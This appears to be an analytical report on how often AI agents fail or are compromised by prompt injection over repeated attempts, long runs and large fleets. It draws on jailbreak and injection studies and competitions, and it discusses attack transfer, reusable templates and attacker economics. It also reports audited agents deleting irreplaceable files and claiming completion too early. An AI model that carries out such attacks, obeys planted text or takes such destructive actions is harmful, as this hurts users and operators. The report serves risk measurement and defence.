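Instead of assuming a single rate, statisticians often assume that each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β). If α is well below 1, most rates are close to zero and a few are much higher. Counting successes over repeated attempts then gives the beta-binomial model, in which the chance of no success in k attempts is a product of k fractions:

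β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is larger than the one before it, because every failure makes it more likely that the scenario is a hard one. For Sol, α ≈ 0.146 and β ≈ 4.55 reproduce both published figures, 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. With these values, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 3.1% to about 0.7% after 15 failures in the same scenario, and rises to about 20% after a success on the first attempt. If attempts were independent and shared a single success rate, it would stay at 3.1% in both cases.

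Two figures can't establish the shape of the distribution, though, because a much cruder model also fits Sol's results. In that model, each attempt has a 13.8% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The two models' predictions agree up to 15 attempts but differ widely at 100.

| Assumption about Sol | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate in every scenario | 3.1% | 38% | 96% |
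| Rates follow the beta distribution | 3.1% | 20% | 37% |
| Some scenarios weak, the rest immune | 3.1% | 20% | 22% |

The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5 extend to 100 attempts, which allows a rough test of both models. A beta-binomial model that matches the results for 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% success within 100. The cruder model, in which each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success in 61% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, predicts 61%. The reported figure is 63%, much closer to the cruder model's prediction. This test covers only one AI model on one benchmark, and the scenarios that look immune may have success rates too low to show up in 100 attempts.

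### Power laws in repeated attempts

Researchers have studied much longer series of attempts on jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues sent models many randomly altered versions of the same harmful request until one got an answer. With 10,000 versions per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose with the number of attempts roughly according to a power law:

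−ln(share of requests that have succeeded within k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. When most requests have succeeded, the left side is almost equal to the share that haven't, so that share shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts doubles. If all requests had the same chance of success on every attempt, the share would shrink by a fixed factor with each additional attempt, which is far faster.

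Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the slower decline in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, as the simple formula implies. The power law appears only in the average over many problems, when enough of them have very low success rates. After k attempts, the problems that remain are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. If the number of such problems shrinks slowly as k grows, the share of problems still unsolved also shrinks slowly.

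In the beta-binomial model, the share of scenarios that have withstood all k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−α) when k is large. With the values fitted to Sol, halving that share would take more than a hundred times as many attempts, whereas 22 more would be enough if attacks had the same 3.1% success rate in every scenario. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues used a beta-binomial model in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) to predict success over many attempts from a small sample, and proposed allocating more of the test budget to the hardest problems.

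A power law describes the range that researchers have tested and may not hold beyond it. For Opus 4.5, the left side of the formula is 3.06 after 1 attempt, 1.09 after 10 and 0.46 after 100. It fell by a factor of 2.8 and then 2.4, which is close to a power law but could equally be the start of a plateau. If it fell by a factor of 2.4 again, the success rate within 1,000 attempts would be about 82%. If the remaining scenarios were immune, the rate would stay near 63%.

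### Why successes kept growing in the competition

In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues say this confirms that even robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. The proportional growth seems at first to conflict with the clustering in the other tests, where additional attempts help less and less.

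The two findings are compatible because they are based on different counts. The competition's curves show all successes, including repeated ones in the same scenario. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, however much that rate varies between scenarios. In the example with ten scenarios, attacks on the weak one would keep succeeding at a steady rate, while the number of broken scenarios would stay at one.

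The competition's results for Opus 4.5 fit this account. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it and succeeded about 60 times, but in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every scenario had had the same success rate and received the same number of attempts, they would have succeeded in about 30. This comparison is weaker than the ones with Shade because Shade made 200 attempts in every scenario, while participants chose where to attack and may have favoured scenarios where they had already succeeded.

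The success rate may also have risen and fallen in ways that cancelled out, so steady growth over the whole competition doesn't show that each attempt had the same chance. Learning from earlier attempts would raise the rate, while running out of easy targets would lower it. Successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them.

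### Consequences for attackers and operators

An attacker gains little by retrying in a situation that is hard to attack, and will usually do better by switching targets. In a poorly defended situation, only a few attempts are needed. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in just one computer-use scenario, at a rate of 7.5%, so ten independent attempts there would succeed at least once 54% of the time. The same calculation with the average rate of 0.54% gives only 5%.

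The average success rate overstates the risk in most situations and greatly understates it in a few. This matters to operators because a company that sells one product may put its agent in much the same situation millions of times. In the weak computer-use scenario, the expected number of compromises is about 14 times what the average implies. In the other 13 scenarios, the number may be very low but isn't necessarily zero. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 200 attempts would all fail 82% of the time.

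The success rate within a fixed number of attempts doesn't show whether successes are concentrated in a few scenarios unless the single-attempt rate is also available. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a Gray Swan tracker in which attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 2.3% could mean that nearly every attack works in about 1 scenario in 43 and almost none work elsewhere, or that each attempt has about a 1 in 650 chance in every scenario. In the first case, an operator could remove most of the danger by taking a tool away from the agent in those few scenarios, while in the second the operator would have to make the agent more resistant in all of them.

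## Does the chance of failure rise or fall as a run goes on?

The formula for independent steps assumes the same chance of failure at every step. But the hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given step after getting that far, may change during a run. If it falls, long runs are safer than short tests suggest, and if it rises, they are more dangerous. Studies from 2026 have found evidence of both, partly because they measure different things.

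### A half-life for AI agents

In talks from 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of making the answer incorrect, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. The argument assumes that e stays the same throughout and that the model never recovers from a wrong token.

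Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same kind of curve to agents. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used data from METR, an organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured how long people took to do them. The length of a task is therefore the time a person needs, not the number of steps the agent takes. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per human minute. The agent then has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

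chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the curve's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the chance of failure per minute is constant, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than a constant chance of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so their predicted success rate at 12 hours was about 0.4%, but their actual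 rate was above 20%. Ord called the results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

### The revision to a falling hazard

Gus Hamilton made such a comparison with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it's constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time t doubles.

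Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant. The better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had much the same k as older ones, and their progress came from a lower hazard at all task lengths.

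The table compares the three curves for agents that all have the same 50% length.

| Task length, relative to the 50% length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| One tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6.3% | 20.3% | 31.4% |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but more failures on short ones, which makes high reliability harder to reach. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes. With k = 0.6, tasks would have to be about half a minute long for the agent to reach the same success rate.

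METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it puts the length at which agents are 99% reliable about 20 times higher. There isn't enough data to choose between the curves, so Ord considers such lengths "deeply uncertain". A safety case for long runs therefore can't rely on extending either curve.

### Why the pooled hazard can fall when no run gets safer

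Hamilton's curve pools many tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Ord warned in a footnote to the original paper that such a mixture makes the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 2% chance of failure per step and the other half carry 0.1%. Runs on the hard tasks fail sooner, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks.

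| Step | Share of surviving runs that are on hard tasks | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 28% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.14% |

The pooled hazard falls by almost nine tenths even though the hazard of each run stays constant. An operator who can't tell the two kinds of task apart is right to worry less about a run that has survived 200 steps, because it's probably on an easy task. But a hard task doesn't get safer as the run goes on, and another 100 steps of it still have an 87% chance of ending in failure.

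*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a pooled curve can't reveal whether the hazard within each task rises or falls, however much data goes into it. Without assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, a pooled Weibull curve with k = 0.6 could come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or higher, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty, and the k fitted to the pooled data was 0.53.

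Comparing repeated runs of a task with single runs of longer tasks can show whether the hazard rises or falls during a run. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the success rate on equally hard two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long task is riskier than another first hour would be, so the tasks with that success rate are shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, they are longer than two hours.

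When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in METR's older data release, a comparison of runs from different batches suggested that the hazard rises within tasks. In the newer release, the result depended on how the human task times were obtained. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of four runs per task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, this result corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

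These results reverse Hamilton's conclusion only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Runs of the same task have to be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, and the spread of difficulty has to be the same for short and long tasks. A two-hour task also has to behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Zhao acknowledges that the apparent rise could instead mean that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty.

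The time a task takes a person is only a rough measure of how many steps an agent needs. *Beyond pass@1* includes document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes but may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. If the longer tasks in a test need fewer steps per human minute, the hazard per human minute will fall even if the hazard per step stays the same.

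### Long chains that succeed more often than predicted

*APIFlow-Bench* comes closer to a controlled test, because its chains of subtasks grow within the same simulated software environment, or "world". The 72.7% success rate, compared with a predicted 35%, was for GPT-5.5. Across all 19 models tested, excluding two worlds with many chains that no model passed, agents passed 74.4% of the 20-part chains. Multiplying each model's success rates on the separate parts gave a prediction of 41.4%.

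For chains of two parts, the prediction and the result were both about 84%, so the whole gap appeared as chains grew from two parts to 20. If the longer chains were continuations of the shorter ones, these figures would imply a chance of failure of about 8% per part over the first two parts and 0.7% per part over the next 18.

That reading is too generous, however, because a 20-part chain can take less work than 20 complete tasks in a row. The agent receives one condensed goal, and the grader checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results on which later parts depend. Successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per part. The agents could skip much of the work that the independent prediction assumes they do.

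The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds. Of the 219 failed runs, 169 left the simulated software in the correct final state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those came from these two worlds. Agents passed 4.2% and 17.9% of the runs there, which implies a pass rate of about 92% in the other seven. Differences in difficulty between worlds can't explain the gap on their own, since the prediction already used each model's success rates in each world. But the concentration suggests that the length of a chain matters mainly because a longer chain is more likely to contain the one part the agent fails. The benchmark is good evidence against predicting success on a chain by multiplying the success rates of separate tasks, but weak evidence that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

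### Accuracy that falls within a run

By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that average accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The study covered 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them well behind the leading models of 2026, on four kinds of artificial task. The agents had to keep account balances, track a changing variable, apply a series of edits to a short string, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain from one point to the next.

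This could happen without a rise in the hazard, which concerns only the first failure. In the string task, one wrong edit spoils every later result, however well the model handles the remaining edits, so later steps can be wrong without being any harder. Mittal's averages also keep runs that have gone wrong, whereas a pooled survival curve drops tasks once they fail. The last third therefore doesn't look better because weak runs have dropped out.

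The tool task offers some evidence that the chance of failure per link rises as the chain gets longer. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. If the chance of failure per link were constant, a success rate of 87% over eight links would mean about 76% over 16. But the published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 runs. The results for some other models are also erratic. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% with four links to 33% with 16.

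Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the growing amount of text the model has to read. Agents that received a shortened history did worse as tasks got longer. But shortening the history also removed some of the agents' earlier work, and the harm from losing it could hide a benefit from having less text. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

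Mittal's projections for longer tasks need particular caution. They start from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step. Multiplying that rate over eight steps gives a 2% chance of getting them all right, yet Mittal projects 42%. For 100 steps Mittal projects 24%, where the same calculation gives practically zero. Averaging over models and tasks of very different reliability could produce such figures, because the most reliable combinations would account for nearly all the long successes. If so, the projections reflect that mix and don't show how any one agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

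### Errors that follow errors

The most direct evidence on what happens inside a run comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 runs by many models. Runs in software engineering and computer use averaged about 30 steps, and some had as many as 200. Human annotators located the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led away from a solution.

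| Kind of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

A wrong step thus makes another one 11 to 14 times as likely. If these rates held throughout a software run, the overall error rate would climb from 3.0% at the first step to about 4.8%, with nearly all of the increase in the first five steps. The chance of a first mistake would stay at 3.0% per step until one occurred. Errors that follow errors therefore raise the error rate early on, but if it keeps rising over hundreds of steps, there must be another cause.

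Mixing may again explain part of the contrast. Suppose that 8% of runs have a 50% chance of error at every step, the other 92% have a 1% chance, and no error affects any other. Because most wrong steps would come from the error-prone runs, the pooled error rate would be 41% after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one, almost exactly the software figures.

Rahman and colleagues have other evidence that errors cause further errors. They used language models to classify every mistake in each run as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two models' classifications matched reasonably well but far from perfectly, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

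Agents often fail to use information that could stop this process. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

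These faults could come early even if the hazard were constant. With a 5% chance of error at every step, half of the first errors in 30-step runs would occur by step 10, because only the first error in each run counts. Some kinds of mistake do seem to become rarer, though. Rahman and colleagues found that setup faults, such as assuming that a program is installed, cluster near the beginning, while faulty checks and premature claims of completion become more common near the end.

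### Whether linked errors make long runs exponentially worse

*Beyond pass@1* claims that positive correlation between errors makes the failure of a long task exponentially more likely than it would be if errors were independent. Its lower limit on the chance of failure grows in proportion to ε × e^(ρT), where T is the number of steps, ε is the chance of error at each step, and ρ is the strength of the correlation. For any fixed positive ρ and ε, this eventually exceeds 1, so the limit can't hold for long enough tasks. The union bound also caps the chance of failure at Tε, which grows only linearly with T when ε is fixed.

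The appendix derives the claim from the variance of the number of errors. Correlation does increase that variance. But when the average number of errors stays the same, a larger variance means more runs with many errors and, for errors that cluster in this way, more runs with none. The appendix instead treats it as a reason to expect fewer clean runs, and gives this upper limit:

chance of no errors ≤ e^(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

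A run of two steps shows the mistake. The chance that both succeed is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the two errors, written ρε² in the appendix, so a positive covariance makes it more likely that both succeed. In the earlier example, two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. The covariance is then 0.09 and the true chance that both succeed is 90%, but the appendix's limit is about 75%.

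The software figures from Rahman and colleagues show the same effect on a longer run. With a steady error rate of 4.8% per step, a 28-step run has a 25% chance of having no errors if errors are independent, and a 42% chance if they cluster as strongly as the measured rates imply.

*Beyond pass@1* supports its claim with two models that did worse on longer tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but its full results are more mixed. The paper assumes that medium tasks have about twice as many steps as short ones, and long tasks about four times as many. On that basis, six of the ten models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, but eight of the ten exceeded it on long tasks. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. This steep drop followed by a plateau looks more like the result of mixing easy and hard tasks than like accelerating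 decay.

The paper also reports that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the agent had completed even one subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. This suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start. Errors building up over a long run can't explain the increase, because the agent had hardly made any progress in these runs. Unlike correlation at a fixed error rate, a rise in the error rate, whether between tasks or within a run, can make long tasks much less reliable than we would predict from short ones.

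### A model with errors, recoveries and failures

A single hazard hides the difference between making a mistake and failing because of it. A simple model separates them with three chances per step:

- a, the chance that an error enters a run that currently has none
- r, the chance that the agent recovers from an error it is carrying
- f, the chance that an error it is carrying becomes a failure, which ends the run

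If none of these happens, the run continues as it was. An error lasts 1/(r + f) steps on average, and it ends in failure with chance f/(r + f). When errors are rare and don't last long, the hazard settles close to the rate at which errors enter multiplied by the share of them that end in failure:

long-run hazard ≈ a × f/(r + f)

If a = 1%, r = 20% and f = 5%, one error in five ends in permanent failure. For a run that begins without errors, the hazard rises from zero at step 1 to 0.05% at step 2, 0.13% at step 5 and 0.18% at step 10, then levels off at 0.19%. The run has an 83% chance of getting through 100 steps without failure, compared with 37% if every error were immediately fatal.

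The next table changes only the chance of recovery.

| Chance of recovery per step | Share of errors that end in failure | Hazard after many steps | No failure in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00% | 46% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.48% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.19% | 83% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.09% | 92% |

The chance that an agent fails at its next step can rise during a run if the agent gets worse at correcting its errors, even if it makes new ones at the same rate. It can fall if the agent meets most of the obstacles early or if feedback makes later mistakes easier to repair. Both could happen in different parts of the same run, so there may be no single answer for all agents.

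Recovery rates vary widely between tasks. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents that made a mistake still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The software agents usually overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning, but a failing test or an error message exposed it. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it, because they got less useful feedback from their environment.

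Combining these figures with the chance of an error after a correct step gives a hazard of about 0.8% per step in software and 4.3% in computer use. New errors were less than twice as frequent in computer use as in software, but almost three times as likely to end in failure. These estimates are rough because a run may contain several separate errors. They also apply to runs of dozens of steps, and *The Horizon Gap* lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

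### What carries over to compromises

All these studies measured ordinary errors or failed tasks. None planted hostile text, so they can't show whether an attack is more likely to succeed at step 500 than at step 5. The Gray Swan competition can't show this either, because each attempt lasted only one turn.

The effect of mixing also applies to compromises, because it follows from arithmetic and not from how agents behave. Some runs read mostly internal files while others open many public web pages, and some situations are much easier to attack than others. The runs that have lasted longest without a compromise will tend to be those in safer situations. A fleet's hazard of compromise could therefore fall with the step number even if the hazard for an agent in a weak situation stayed the same.

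Recovery carries over much less. If one message can send the mailbox to a stranger, f is 100% as soon as the agent accepts the instruction, and r no longer matters. The hazard is then the chance that the agent meets planted text at that step and obeys it. Some attacks need several actions, such as finding a file, copying it and sending it, which gives the agent some time to notice. The 72% recovery rate in software engineering is still a poor guide here, because it depended on tests and error messages that exposed the mistake, and a successful theft may not fail a test or produce an error message.

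The chance of compromise at each step could also rise during a run because planted text may stay in the material the model reads from then on. An instruction that the agent ignored at first could still influence it when a suitable tool or document appears. But the agent's software may remove the text when it shortens the agent's history. Measuring the effect would require planting the same text at different points in otherwise identical runs and following each run to its end.

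Ordinary errors can be irreversible too. In a safety audit, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark counted as a success, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was running out of space and began deleting files. The audit doesn't give a rate per step, so it can't establish that unsafe actions become more likely at each step as a run goes on, but it does show that a longer run can create dangers, such as running out of space, that a shorter one never reaches.

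## Do many runs of the same model fail together?

Runs of the same model tend to fail together when they read the same hostile text in similar situations. For a given chance of failure per run, this doesn't change the expected number of compromises in a fleet, but it changes how many happen at once. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time, although only 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded.

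### What the runs have in common

Every run of a model uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to text. Runs can still differ, because users ask for different things and the model usually picks each word partly at random. This randomness may add less variety than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the randomness setting didn't solve the problem.

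The developer's instructions are another shared cause. A company that sells an assistant usually puts the same instructions before every customer's request, so any gap in them affects every run. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, with attacks from an earlier public contest. The instructions for the contest's email assistant included two warnings against obeying commands found in emails. About 7% of the attacks worked with both warnings in place, and 25% worked with neither. Either warning alone kept the rate near 7%. An operator who deleted both from a product would raise the risk in all of its runs at once.

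Many runs also read the same popular web pages, install the same code packages, and face the same attackers, who reuse attacks that work. The 50 most active of the competition's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

### Rerunning an attack on the same model

The rerun results give a rough estimate of how strongly two runs are linked. Suppose two runs of Opus 4.5 read the same planted text in the same situation. Let p be the average chance that a text succeeds, and c the chance that it succeeds in one run given that it has succeeded in the other. If the runs were independent, c would equal p. For two events with the same chance p, the correlation is

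correlation = (c − p)/(1 − p)

It is 0 for independent runs and 1 for runs that always fail together. With p = 0.5% and c = 50%, it is about 0.50.

This estimate is imprecise because Dziemian and colleagues reran only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, once each. But even if only one in five had worked again, an attack that succeeded in one run would still have been 40 times as likely as average to succeed in the other.

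A single rerun also can't show whether each text works about half the time, or whether half of the texts work nearly always and the rest succeeded the first time by luck. If 1,000 runs read the same text that has worked once before, the expected number of compromises is about 500 in both cases, compared with five for an average attempt. The actual number will be close to 500 if every text works half the time, but close to either 1,000 or zero if each text works nearly always or hardly ever.

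### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues also tried attacks that had succeeded against one model on other models. Attacks that had broken the most robust model worked on all the others, but attacks that had broken weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

| Model the attacks had first fooled | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
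| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The high transfer rates could have other causes. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so some of the attacks on Opus 4.5 may have started as attacks on weaker models. Attackers also broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and those may be scenarios where any model is easy to attack.

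Dividing a fleet between several models protects an operator much better against an attacker who has practised on a weak model than against one who has already broken the strongest model. An attack practised on a weak model will probably fail against the runs on the strongest one.

Some attacks also carry over between tasks. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks with nearly the same wording in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, with only a sentence or a few words changed. They succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The other four groups each covered between three and eight scenarios. Four of the five templates, including the one used in the largest group, each came from a single participant.

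The 63 attacks show that an attacker who has found one working text may need only small edits to use it against a different product. They don't show that the template works everywhere, because they cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. The count also leaves out failed attempts with the template, so it doesn't measure how often the template succeeds.

Russinovich's replays provide a second measurement, on models the original attackers had never targeted. In the contest, called LLMail-Inject, participants made more than 460,000 attempts to hijack email assistants protected by various defences. Russinovich took the roughly 2,000 texts that had fully succeeded and replayed them on gpt-oss-20b, and most of them also on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Of the 1,537 texts replayed on both models, 105 worked on gpt-oss-20b and 117 on Qwen3-30B. If the two models' failures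 were independent, about eight texts would have worked on both (105 × 117/1,537), but 62 did.

An attack that fooled gpt-oss-20b had a 59% chance of fooling Qwen3-30B, compared with 7.6% for all the replayed attacks. Part of this overlap comes from the type of attack. At least 90% of the successful attacks on each model imitated the format in which a model receives its conversation, and attacks of this type worked between 10% and 30% of the time. Even if each of them had a 30% chance of fooling Qwen3-30B, regardless of whether it had fooled gpt-oss-20b, only about 32 would have fooled both models, so the two models must also be vulnerable to many of the same individual texts.

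Most of the texts still failed on both models, and transfer was also unreliable within the contest. Teams sometimes submitted the same text against both of the contest's models under the same defence. When a text had worked on one model, it worked on the other in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%), with rates from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence. Because the teams chose which texts to resubmit, 14.3% isn't a general transfer rate, but it is a reason not to treat the 44% to 81% for attacks on Opus 4.5 as typical.

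### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Language models also tend to make the same ordinary errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

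These figures show how alike the mistakes are, but not how often two models are wrong at the same time. A measure called error consistency captures that. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance. Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

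error consistency = (observed match − chance match)/(1 − chance match)

Error consistency would be 0.5 if the two models' results matched 91% of the time. For two equally accurate models, it equals the correlation used above for reruns.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. It found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Relying on a second, equally good model to catch the first one's errors may therefore become less realistic over time.

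Forecasting errors can be highly correlated simply because the models are forecasting the same events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But an error here is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always gave a probability near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

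Kim and colleagues also simulated how linked judgements affect hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be due to error. But the simulation shows that many separate decisions provide little protection when the models used tend to make the same judgements.

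None of these studies tested agents on long tasks, and the models in the 2025 studies are now old. But the studies compared different models. Two runs of the same model share the same weights, so their ordinary errors on the same question are likely to be at least as closely linked as those of two different models.

### Two fleets that expect one compromise a year

Suppose two fleets each carry out a million runs a year. In the independent fleet, every run has a separate one-in-a-million chance of compromise. In the linked fleet, runs are compromised only if a shared trigger occurs, such as a hostile edit to a popular page. The trigger has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and it compromises 100 runs when it does. Both fleets average one compromise a year.

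| | Independent fleet | Linked fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compromises per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | over 99.99% | 9.6% |
| Average number in a year that has any | 1.6 | 100 |
| Expected number per year beyond the first ten | 0.00000001 | 0.9 |

If each compromise does the same harm regardless of the others, the two fleets cause equal harm on average. An operator who pays a fixed amount per incident, such as for one investigation and one repair, would prefer the linked fleet because it has far fewer incidents.

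The linked fleet is worse when harm grows faster than the number of runs hit. If a company's security staff can contain only ten compromises a year, nearly all of the linked fleet's compromises exceed that limit, as the last row of the table shows. Stolen information can also be more useful to an attacker in combination. A hundred employees' mailboxes from the same company could reveal enough to break into its network, even if each one reveals little. If harm grew with the square of the number of runs hit, the expected harm would be 2 units a year for the independent fleet and 100 for the linked one.

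### How an attacker changes the calculation

The 1% chance of a trigger makes sense for an accident, but an attacker's effort depends on the potential gain. When many runs share a flaw, an attacker who finds it once can use it against all of them.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a text that works half the time, and each compromised mailbox is worth $5 to the attacker. Each exposure then earns $2.50 on average, so the attacker breaks even after 4,000 exposures. If each user is exposed once, attacking an assistant with 1,000 users would bring in only $2,500, while attacking one with a million users would bring in $2.5 million. If every mailbox needed its own $10,000 text, attacking either assistant would lose money.

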